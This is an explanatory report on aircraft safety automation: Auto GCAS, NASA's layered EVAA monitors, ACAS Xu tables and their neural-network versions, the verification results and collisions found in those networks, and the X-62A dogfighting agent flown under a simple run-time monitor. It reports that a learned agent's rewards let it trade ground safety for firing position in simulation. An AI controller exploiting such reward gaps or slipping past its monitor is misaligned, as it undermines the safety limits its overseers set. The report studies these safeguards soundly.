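In 2003 the defence secretary ordered the services to halve their fatal aircraft accidents. The Air Force turned to automation partly because a Pentagon safety council concluded that training alone could not further reduce controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground (Trombetta, 2016, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*).

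The system reached the F-16 fleet in 2014 and 2015 and the F-35 fleet in late 2019, according to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. FliegerWeb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that installation on the F-35A began seven years earlier than planned. The US Navy is set to install the system on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

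The latest official count seems to be 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, from the undated Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives a total of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The two counts are consistent if Lockheed Martin's is newer and includes one more save. An earlier AFRL count, of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, also had one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet had two people aboard.

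Counting a "save" assumes that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Some pilots might have woken up in time, as a Taiwanese pilot without Auto GCAS did in December 2025, after falling from 20,000 feet to 6,000 while his wingman called to him. But if the system works as designed, it takes over when a pilot has less than 1.5 seconds left to act, so few of the pilots counted as saved would have recovered by themselves. The number of saves is therefore much stronger evidence of a system's effect than the 13,000 targets that Maven "helped" to strike.

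AFRL also says that controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, which implies that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The 98% looks like an engineering estimate rather than a result from service. It probably dates from the test programme, because Hobbs and colleagues give the same number as the system's reliability and say that knowing it made test pilots trust the system more.

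Auto GCAS can only save an aircraft that can still fly. In December 2025 an F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost thrust at low altitude over California after two blades broke inside its engine. The pilot ejected about four minutes later, according to Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026). A pull-up trades speed for height, so without thrust it would have delayed the crash by seconds at most.

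Another F-16 crashed in a field in South Korea in 2023 after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). A failure like this can disable Auto GCAS, because the software must not act if the equipment it depends on has failed. It also cannot avoid an obstacle missing from its map, such as a newly built mast.

Some F-16s still don't have the system, including a Taiwanese F-16V that crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. Doubts remained after the crash about why installation had taken so long. Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight controls, and Lockheed Martin had to develop a partly digital replacement before Auto GCAS could steer them. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), Taiwan's defence minister expected the first installations by the end of 2026 and the last by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor cautioned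 against blaming the crash on the missing system, because it would not have worked if the jet's mission computer had failed.

### Drones and other aircraft that can't pull 5 g

A fighter can avoid the ground with a single hard pull-up, but a cargo aircraft can't perform one and many drones can't climb steeply. Trombetta, an Air Force major, tested an alternative on a Learjet, using real terrain data but flying in a simulated landscape. His software predicted three or five escape paths, some of them turning left or right. It waited until every path would hit the ground within a safety margin, then took the one that would collide last. He concluded that three paths were enough if all of them included a climb.

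Small drones can turn much more tightly than fighters, but they may not climb steeply enough to clear rising ground. By the formula above, a drone flying at 40 knots and pulling 2 g needs only about five metres of altitude to come out of a 30-degree dive. Its turn radius is about 25 metres, compared with nearly 1,400 metres for an F-16 turning at 5 g and 500 knots. But if the drone can climb at only 5 degrees and the hillside ahead rises at 20, it has to turn away to avoid the hill.

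In May 2012, NASA tested a small-drone version of Auto GCAS on a research drone called DROID. The method needs so little computing power that the software ran as an app on an Android smartphone linked to the autopilot. The drone repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply to avoid mountains and ridges, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto-GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012).

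A harder problem for drones is that nobody is aboard to notice a mistake. An F-16 pilot can look outside, see that the ground is far below and cancel a false fly-up, but a drone's operator relies on a radio link, which a ridge can block just as the drone approaches it. The first rule of Auto GCAS also gives a drone less protection. When the fighter's software detects a fault and disengages, the pilot flies the jet, whereas a drone may be left under the control of an autopilot that uses the same faulty data.

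NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which Skoog's team developed with the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon, is a layered design. The bottom layer is the software that flies the mission, which may be complex and hard to verify. Above it are several separate monitors, each for one danger, such as the ground, other aircraft or the edge of a no-fly zone. Hook and Skoog prefer these to one large monitor because several simple programs are easier to check and less likely to fail together. In NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, Skoog explains that a central function then gives control to the task with the most serious consequences. NASA calls this function the Moral Compass, but it is a set of priorities that people write before the flight.

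Suppose a drone is following a planned route towards a ridge, and the only way round it is through a no-fly zone. The route-following software would keep the drone going straight, the boundary monitor would block a turn and the ground monitor would trigger one. The ground monitor should take priority if the zone only keeps the drone off private land, but if the zone protects a crowded stadium, losing the drone may be better. NASA has tested a simpler version of this conflict in flight, with a route to follow, a no-fly zone and an obstacle 600 feet tall.

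The rules rank human safety above property and property above the mission, and they may let a drone destroy itself to avoid an aircraft with people aboard. A military user might want a different order. For example, a commander could reasonably value a few more minutes of video over a cheap drone, which would put the mission above property.

The design also includes an integrity manager, which detects some of the errors a pilot would notice. It checks that the system is healthy and that incoming data are consistent. For instance, it should reject a reported drone position that jumps two kilometres in a second. EVAA also has a second switch for use when data become unreliable, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency. On an F-16, equally unreliable data would shut Auto GCAS down.

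The layers above the mission software follow fixed rules, even if the mission software has learned its behaviour from data. NASA gives the rule-based layers higher authority so that the learned software can meet a less demanding safety standard. This design protects the drone only from dangers that someone has written a monitor for, and the monitors NASA describes do not judge whether a target is lawful.

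There is much less evidence for EVAA than for Auto GCAS on fighters. NASA aimed to fly part of a mission without a radio link or a safety pilot standing by. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that the Covid-19 lockdown forced the team to move from flight tests to simulators. Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA later delivered a version of the software to several other agencies for possible military and civil use. The armed forces do not appear to have announced a drone in regular service that uses it.

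## Keeping drones clear of other aircraft

A drone can use a stored map to avoid hills, but a map can't show where other aircraft are or when they will turn. The drone therefore needs detect and avoid, the sensors and logic that do the job of a pilot looking out and steering clear. ACAS Xu, a leading US system, chooses manoeuvres from large tables that engineers compute before the flight. Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, and later work showed that an early set of these networks could steer a drone into a collision. The published standard uses the tables. Over a battlefield, where drones share the air with shells and missiles, safety depends more on planning, and the Pentagon has tested separate planning software.

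### Flying without a lookout

International rules make the pilot in command responsible for keeping well clear of other traffic, even where air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart. In a cockpit, the pilot does this largely by looking out of the window. A fully autonomous drone has no pilot to do this. Riedel (2025) points out in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the pilot of a remotely flown drone works in a ground station with a limited view of what is around the aircraft.

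The armed forces have mostly managed without a substitute by keeping other aircraft away from their drones. They can fly a drone in airspace closed to other traffic, send a crewed aircraft as an escort, or watch the area with a ground radar and warn the drone's pilot by radio. All of these limit where the drone can go. An escort needs a crew, fuel and decent weather, and a radar covers only the area around its site. The Air Force still uses reserved airspace for its newest drones. *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming* (Singsit, 2026) reports a flight by one experimental model at the Nevada Test and Training Range, a large military area.

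Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last safeguard, which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is near. TCAS finds other aircraft through their transponders, radios that reply to queries from other aircraft and ground stations. It cannot detect a glider without a transponder, or a military aircraft whose crew has switched off the transponder to hide from an enemy. An airline pilot may still see the glider, but a drone has no pilot on board and needs its own radar or camera to detect it.

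### Putting numbers on "well clear"

The rules for pilots do not define "well clear" as a specific distance. Pilots can judge it by eye, but software needs numerical limits. Under the US definition for cruising flight, a drone is no longer well clear when three conditions hold at once: the two aircraft are within 450 feet vertically, they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and a quantity called modified tau is 35 seconds or less.

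Modified tau is roughly the time left until the aircraft are closest. If r is the horizontal distance between them, c is the speed at which they are closing and D is 4,000 feet, then

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c).

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, each at 200 knots. They close at 400 knots, or 675 feet per second. At 3 nautical miles (18,228 feet), modified tau is

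(18,228² − 4,000²) / (18,228 × 675) ≈ 26 seconds.

The drone is therefore no longer well clear. It reached the 35-second limit at about 4 nautical miles, so its pilot should have started turning before then.

Dividing the distance by the closing speed would give almost the same result, 27 seconds. The modification matters when aircraft approach each other slowly. If the light aircraft is 4,500 feet away and closing at only 20 knots, the two aircraft are so close that a small turn by either could quickly become dangerous. Simple division gives a safe-looking 133 seconds, but modified tau is 28 seconds, so the drone has lost well clear.

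The pilot's reaction uses up some of this time. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, simulated delays of 1 second for an automatic response, 4 seconds for a quick remote pilot and 12 seconds for a slow one, perhaps because of a call to a controller. The table applies these delays to the head-on encounter, assuming that the drone then turns at 3 degrees per second and the other aircraft flies straight on.

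| Distance when the warning comes | Delay before the drone turns | Closest approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 nautical miles | 1 second | about 5,600 feet |
| 3 nautical miles | 4 seconds | about 4,400 feet |
| 3 nautical miles | 12 seconds | about 1,900 feet |
| 4 nautical miles | 12 seconds | about 4,800 feet |

One extra mile of warning makes up for most of the slow pilot's delay. But a small radar may not detect an aircraft without a transponder until it is about 3.5 nautical miles away. In this encounter, the drone would lose well clear before its radar detected the other aircraft. Researchers have therefore proposed a smaller well-clear volume for aircraft without transponders, with a radius of 2,200 feet.

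Large volumes also cause needless alerts. The NASA study *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations* found that near airports the standard thresholds set off so many alerts that pilots had trouble telling safe traffic from real conflicts. They responded more slowly than pilots in earlier tests of cruising flight, and failed to stay well clear more often and by larger margins.

A remote pilot decides how to respond to well-clear guidance, often with a controller, and is therefore in the loop. If the pilot does not respond to a last-resort warning, the drone's flight computer may carry out the manoeuvre itself, so the pilot is on the loop for that decision.

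### How ACAS Xu picks a manoeuvre

ACAS Xu is the drone version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems that the Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS. TCAS compares an encounter with fixed thresholds, whereas the designers of ACAS Xu modeled the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present situation, the chosen action and chance. They assigned a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert, and had a computer find the actions with the lowest expected total penalty.

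The computer does this by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. Imagine that an intruder is on a collision course and that every ten seconds the drone can either wait or turn. A collision costs 1,000 points and a turn costs 10. Each time the drone waits, there is a 50% chance that the intruder turns away by itself. A turn fails to prevent the collision 20% of the time if it starts 10 seconds before impact, 1% of the time at 20 seconds and 0.5% of the time at 30 seconds. (All these numbers are invented.)

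With 10 seconds left, waiting loses 500 points on average and turning loses 10 + 200 = 210. The drone should turn, so the average loss from this situation is 210. With 20 seconds left, waiting has a 50% chance of leading to this situation, so it loses 105 points on average.

| Time to impact | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of turning | Entry in the table |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 | 210 | Turn |
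| 20 seconds | 105 | 20 | Turn |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 15 | Wait |

The drone should wait at 30 seconds, since the danger may pass, and turn at 20. If only one intruder in ten turned away, waiting at 30 seconds would carry a penalty of 18 points, and the drone should turn at once. The right entry depends on how the designers expect other aircraft to behave. Engineers test collision-avoidance systems on simulated encounters modelled on long records of real traffic, but a fighter dodging a missile would fly quite differently from the aircraft in those records.

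The real table for horizontal manoeuvres covers far more situations. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million combinations of seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are too close in height, and the system's previous advice. For each combination, the table holds a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The table includes the previous advice so that the system does not keep switching between left and right.

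In flight, the software estimates the situation from its sensors and looks up the nearest entries in its table. Because the sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible positions for the intruder, weights them by likelihood and picks the option with the best average score. For several intruders, it combines the scores for each one. NASA successfully tested ACAS Xu on Ikhana, one of its research drones, in 2014.

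### From a table to 45 neural networks

The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing entries where neighbouring scores barely differed, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on many aircraft. Julian and colleagues wanted a version below 120 megabytes, because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

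They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A network stores a formula instead of every score, much as the equation of a straight line can replace a long list of points that lie close to it. The final design used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft are too close in height, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total.

The formula is only approximate, and small errors can change which option ranks first when two scores are nearly equal. If the table gives a left turn 80 and a right turn 79, a network that is wrong by one point on each may rank the right turn higher. The researchers therefore trained their network with heavier penalties for errors that could change which option came first. The network then agreed with the table on 90% to 94% of turns, compared with 72% to 74% under ordinary training.

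In millions of simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attributed the improvement to the networks' smooth output, which removed abrupt jumps between neighbouring entries in the table. But simulations can miss rare failures, and a network also produces outputs for countless untested situations that fall between the tested ones.

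### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that could check some of these situations all at once. The networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If engineers know which units are on, meaning that they pass numbers on, the network reduces to linear equations. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations to try. Reluplex starts without assuming whether most units are on or off, repairs contradictions as they appear, and splits the problem into cases only where it has to.

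The program looks for an input that breaks a given rule. If it can show that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the specified range. The team tested ten rules.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead (two rules) | Proved for 42 networks each |
| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
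| Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, broken by 35 |
| Never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| After a weak left turn, with a large height difference, continue it or advise "clear of conflict" | Broken by the 1 network tested |
| Four other rules, such as turning strongly right when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | Proved for 1 network each |

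The researchers accepted the 35 violations because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. That may be sensible, but it means the rule did not describe what the engineers wanted. The other violation was a real disagreement with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and although the team kept the rounding errors small, they could not guarantee that none affected a result. A bigger limitation is that the rules cover only one piece of advice at a time. Katz and colleagues left open whether a drone that followed the advice from start to finish would avoid a collision, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that it would.

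### Collisions the networks would cause

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the neural networks were safe but found collisions. They started from every possible near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no longer separated in height, and worked back one second at a time to see whether an encounter that began more than 10 nautical miles away could lead to one. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed the collisions they found on the original networks to check that rounding had not caused them.

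The analysis favoured the system by assuming that the drone had perfect sensors and turned at once, and that the intruder flew in a straight line. The search still found a collision in less than a minute. In one case the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder came from behind, and the drone was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back towards the intruder.

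Bak and Tran proved the system safe under narrower conditions. When the intruder could fly at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, they could prove safety for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner, but not for one flying at 950 to 1,000. They also proved the system safe when the drone flew at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. Both proofs cover only the rounded version. The networks Bak and Tran tested were an early prototype, so later ones might do better.

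Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Engineers had earlier evaluated the system using 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, a batch of that size produced 0.07 collisions on average, so most batches would have contained none.

The usual measure of safety can also hide near collisions that a system causes. Engineers calculate a risk ratio by dividing the risk of a near collision when the system is in use by the risk without it. If 200 in a million encounters end in a near collision without the system and 20 with it, the ratio is 0.1, a 90% reduction in risk. The ratio would be the same even if the aircraft would have passed safely without the system in five of those 20 encounters.

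*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks directly with the tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries for "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those that call for a turn. Since most entries don't call for a turn, a network can match almost all of the table and still do badly when another aircraft is close.

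These figures are much worse than the 90% to 94% that Julian and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from the larger tables that Boniol and colleagues used, which have about 450 million entries, nearly four times as many as the earlier version. A mismatch may also be harmless, since a weak left turn may avoid the intruder just as well as a strong one.

Four of the ten Reluplex rules fail on the tables themselves. One is the rule about turning strongly right when an intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for the network that applies when the system has not yet advised a turn. The matching table also follows it, but two of the other four tables do not. The tables may be wrong there, or the rule may be too strict. Software can check every entry against a rule, but engineers have to decide whether to change the table or the rule.

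### The standard uses tables

The published standards for ACAS Xu are RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) and its European counterpart, EUROCAE's *ED-275*, whose Vol. II describes the algorithms. According to Stroeve and Kroon, the system in these standards uses 5 gigabytes of lookup tables. It does not use the neural networks, so the collisions that Bak and Tran found are evidence against the networks but not against equipment built to the standards.

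Memory is still a problem. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note that the latest version of one widely used flight computer has 512 megabytes, about a tenth of what the tables need. They propose keeping a neural network but storing a small table of every entry it gets wrong. The software checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In their tests on simplified versions of ACAS X, the networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the small tables corrected the rest.

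The combined system is guaranteed to be right only at the points in the original table, not in situations between them. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones the researchers compressed. Regulators have issued only initial guidance on certifying neural networks, and engineers have so far fitted them into the existing approval process only for less critical functions.

Boniol and colleagues turn each table into a chain of yes-or-no questions about the encounter, rather than a neural network, and merge the chains wherever they continue in the same way. This shrinks the five tables from about 4.7 gigabytes to 12 megabytes and gives exactly the same advice. But the method discards the scores and keeps only the best option, so it can't combine the dangers from several intruders, which is a serious drawback for a drone flying in a swarm or near a busy airport.

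Even with exact tables, ACAS Xu gives poor advice in some encounters. Stroeve and Kroon simulated pairs of drones using the system and found that some never reached their destinations, because the two drones kept turning away from each other, turning back on course and meeting again. The drones also often failed to stay well clear of each other, and the results were sensitive to delays and sensor errors. The researchers attribute the problems to ACAS Xu taking into account where aircraft are and how they are moving, but not where they are going.

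They tested an alternative in which the drones share their planned routes and one computer adjusts all the routes. None of the drones in their simulations got stuck or lost well clear. However, they simulated only a handful of encounters and assumed that the drones could exchange data instantly. In war, jamming could block the exchange, and a drone that broadcast its route would help the enemy shoot it down.

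### Sharing the sky over a battlefield

Armed forces normally keep drones clear of other aircraft by fixing routes and zones in advance. In a joint operation, one commander usually has authority over the airspace, and staff issue an airspace control order that lists who may use which part of it and when. An altitude block assigns a band of heights to one group of users. For example, helicopters and small drones might fly below 3,000 feet and jets above. A restricted operations zone reserves a volume of air for a particular activity, such as a drone circling over a town or an artillery battery firing, and closes it to everyone else.

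The method is simple and works without a data link, but it wastes airspace. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees that lands 24 kilometres away rises to 6 kilometres and stays in the air for about 70 seconds. If staff close the airspace along its path for half an hour, the shell is in flight for only 4% of that time. A drone that needs to cross has to wait or go around, and if the guns need to fire at short notice, somebody must first make sure that every aircraft has left.

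In 2020, DARPA began a programme called Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE) to make this quicker. DARPA's *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020) describes a shared picture of the airspace built with cheap sensors and AI. Software can use this picture to look for a route or time that keeps a drone away from a shell, instead of closing the whole area to one of them. According to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA, Industry Partners Demonstrate Airspace Deconfliction Software*, the programme also aims to connect Army and Air Force systems so that they can find free airspace for long-range fire.

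Some early work was about passing data between the services. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* describes a joint experiment run from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Shephard Media's *US battle labs assess AI-based programme for airspace deconfliction* describes a test of this kind in which success meant that an Army centre in Kansas received every friendly aircraft track that Nellis sent. This step was necessary because software can't plan around an aircraft missing from its data, but it did not test how good the routes were.

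In late 2022 the software planned flight paths in a simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. DARPA (2023) reported that it kept friendly missiles, artillery fire, drones and crewed aircraft apart while avoiding enemy fire. The most recent public test seems to have been at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a 2025 exercise in California with real and simulated forces. According to Shephard Media's *US services test Raytheon ASTARTE AI-enabled software system*, soldiers and airmen jointly attacked targets with artillery, aircraft and attack helicopters, and the manufacturer says operators used the software to generate courses of action.

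DARPA and the services do not appear to have published how many conflicts the software missed, how much airspace it freed or how long staff would have needed without it. A fair test would give the same battle to staff with the software and staff using only airspace control orders, then count each group's delayed missions and near misses. It should also include cases where the data is wrong, such as when a drone has drifted off its route or a battery fires early.

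A planning system and a collision-avoidance system could also work against each other. Suppose ASTARTE routes a drone just outside the path of artillery fire and a helicopter appears ahead. ACAS Xu may turn the drone towards the shells, because its tables cover other aircraft but not artillery. The drone would need another monitor for the closed artillery zone and a rule for which danger takes priority, like the ranking in NASA's layered ground-avoidance software.

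### Recent tests on drones

There is little public evidence about detect-and-avoid systems on US military drones. It is unclear how many of the larger types in service, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, can use them to fly in ordinary civil airspace without an escort or ground radar.

Vigilant Aerospace, an Oklahoma company, recently tested software that it originally developed for the Air Force. According to Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*, one configuration receives the position broadcasts of other aircraft, and the other adds a small radar to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Both use ACAS X algorithms and can send avoidance commands to the autopilot. The company says the flights confirmed that the software detects traffic and generates manoeuvres. But it tested the civilian version, mostly at a university airfield, and the article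 gives no miss distances or failure rates.

General Atomics has tested a simpler safeguard on its jet-powered MQ-20 Avenger drone. FlightGlobal's *GA-ASI advances Avenger autonomy tests with simulated air-to-air engagement* reports the company's statement that the drone operated with "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones that people had set beforehand. Such zones could let a drone follow an airspace control order without constant instructions from its operator. But if an artillery battery moves during the flight, someone has to send the drone a new zone over a link that an enemy may be jamming.

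## The X-62A, a fighter flown by learned software

The software that has flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, learned its manoeuvres through trial and error in simulated fights, whereas the neural networks in ACAS Xu imitate a table that engineers had already computed. In September 2023 it flew the jet in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, a first according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over. The Air Force could fly such unproven software because an older, much simpler system monitored the aircraft and could cut the software off.

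### A 5–0 win in a simulator

DARPA started with a tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in dogfights, close-range fights in which each aircraft tries to point its nose at the other. Researchers call such a program an agent, meaning here that it chooses how to move the controls. The winning agent came from Heron Systems, which the drone company Shield AI bought in 2021, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Heron's agent then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in a separate match, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021).

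The simulator favoured the software by giving each agent the opponent's exact position and movement, even when a pilot might have lost sight of the other jet. The agent that beat the human pilot had also not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). Its opponent had presumably spent years learning to obey them. The two scores are good evidence that software can outfly experts in a simulator, but weaker evidence that it can do so in the air.

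### How the agent learned

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours actions that bring more reward. Lockheed Martin's agent received the state of the fight as a list of numbers, including both aircraft's position, speed and attitude. It set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times a second.

No gun fired in the simulation. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the opponent lost health at a rate of

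(3,000 − d) / 2,500 per second,

so an aircraft 500 feet away lost health five times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. A beginner flying at random would almost never get its opponent into the cone, and would therefore have nothing to learn from. The engineers added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for letting the opponent do the same.

The agent also had to learn from rewards that came some time after an action. The training method multiplied a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1% of its value (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), so the networks that moved the controls learned mainly from the next few seconds. The team trained three of these networks, one to manoeuvre for a position behind the opponent and two to take shots. A fourth network chose between them ten times a second. Ten seconds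 was only 100 steps for this network, so a reward that far away kept about 37% of its value, and training put more weight on preparing for a later shot.

The agent first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent itself, a method called self-play. The agent fought about 30 kinds of opponent besides itself, most often those it still had trouble beating. Each of the three flying networks took up to a month to train. A weakness of training this way is that a human opponent may do something that none of the training opponents did.

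Rewards also let an agent trade safety for other gains. An agent that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight, and the engineers added a penalty that rose steeply between about 1,400 and 1,200 feet. In the network that chose between flying styles, this penalty reached about 4 points, while a good firing position earned about 5. Because no rule kept the agent away from the ground, it could still gain about a point at 1,200 feet by staying low for a good shot.

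### Rules the simulator had left out

The simulations also had no rule against breaking the aircraft. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the developers added structural limits before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. If a simulated jet could pull 12 g without damage and the real one only 9 g, the simulated jet would turn about a third faster at the same speed. An agent trained in that simulation would learn to win with turns that could damage a real aircraft, and would then have to learn to fight without them.

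No public account describes an agent breaking a safety rule in the air during the 2023 tests. DARPA said in a video quoted by The War Zone that there were no violations of the training rules. The known conflict between the agents and the safety rules therefore occurred in simulation.

Other differences between the simulator and the aircraft were harder to foresee. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose the identical fight on another. The two machines' graphics chips gave results that differed by about one part in a million, and at 50 decisions a second these differences built up. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals. A real jet differs from its simulation by far more than this, because of gusts, sensor errors and changes in fuel weight. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, which flies the X-62A,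 told the Associated Press that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork" (Fortune, 2024). The school feeds data from each flight back into the simulator (KSL, *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*).

### 21 flights against other aircraft and alone

The X-62A can imitate other aircraft, so engineers could connect an agent to it much as they would to a simulator. They loaded the first agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in early December 2022, according to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By the end of the year, agents from DARPA and the Air Force's research laboratory had flown the jet for more than 17 hours on 12 flights, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force AI-powered F-16 training jet takes the skies*.

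DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA's programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the dogfights came after these 21 flights, but the official accounts are less clear about whether the total includes them.

In the dogfights, the X-62A first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with the other jet. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That figure is probably the jets' closing speed. If so, they would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

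The safety pilots were on the loop, since they could disconnect the agent at any time. Kohler writes that they never used the safety switch in the dogfights, and Hefron said that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if pilots needed to step in on one flight in ten, there would be an 11% chance of 21 flights without an intervention (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). The team also reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so no version flew all 21.

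The automatic safety system could also have acted without anyone using the switch. Gray has described what it feels like when the system acts, but he did not say whether this happened in the dogfights.

The Air Force has kept the results of the dogfights secret. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, after about two dozen similar flights. Shield AI's president told The War Zone that its agent wins 99.9% of engagements. He did not say how many fights this covered or who the opponents were, and his company sells the software. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, showed his confidence in the aircraft by flying in its front seat on 2 May 2024.

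### A simple monitor for complex software

The X-62A's automatic protection dates from the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Gray said this made the tests no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The system is an example of run-time assurance, the method behind Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues describe its usual parts:

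- The complex controller, here the learned agent, proposes a movement of the controls.
- The monitor checks whether the aircraft would still be safe after that movement.
- The backup controller has a simple, trusted manoeuvre ready.
- The switching rule passes on the agent's command if the monitor finds it safe, and uses the backup otherwise.

Engineers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the aircraft is back within its limits, it may repeat the unsafe command, and the aircraft may jerk back and forth. The X-62A avoids this by handing control to a pilot. Another solution is a filter that changes the agent's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a backup.

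The monitor does not depend on how the agent works, so engineers can change the agent without verifying the monitor again. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said this let the team update agents and fly them again within hours. Without the monitor, the team would have found it very hard to justify changing 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in less than a year.

As with Auto GCAS, the aircraft is safe only while the backup can still keep it within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit the wall, but it can no longer stop in time.

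### Keeping an aircraft above a floor

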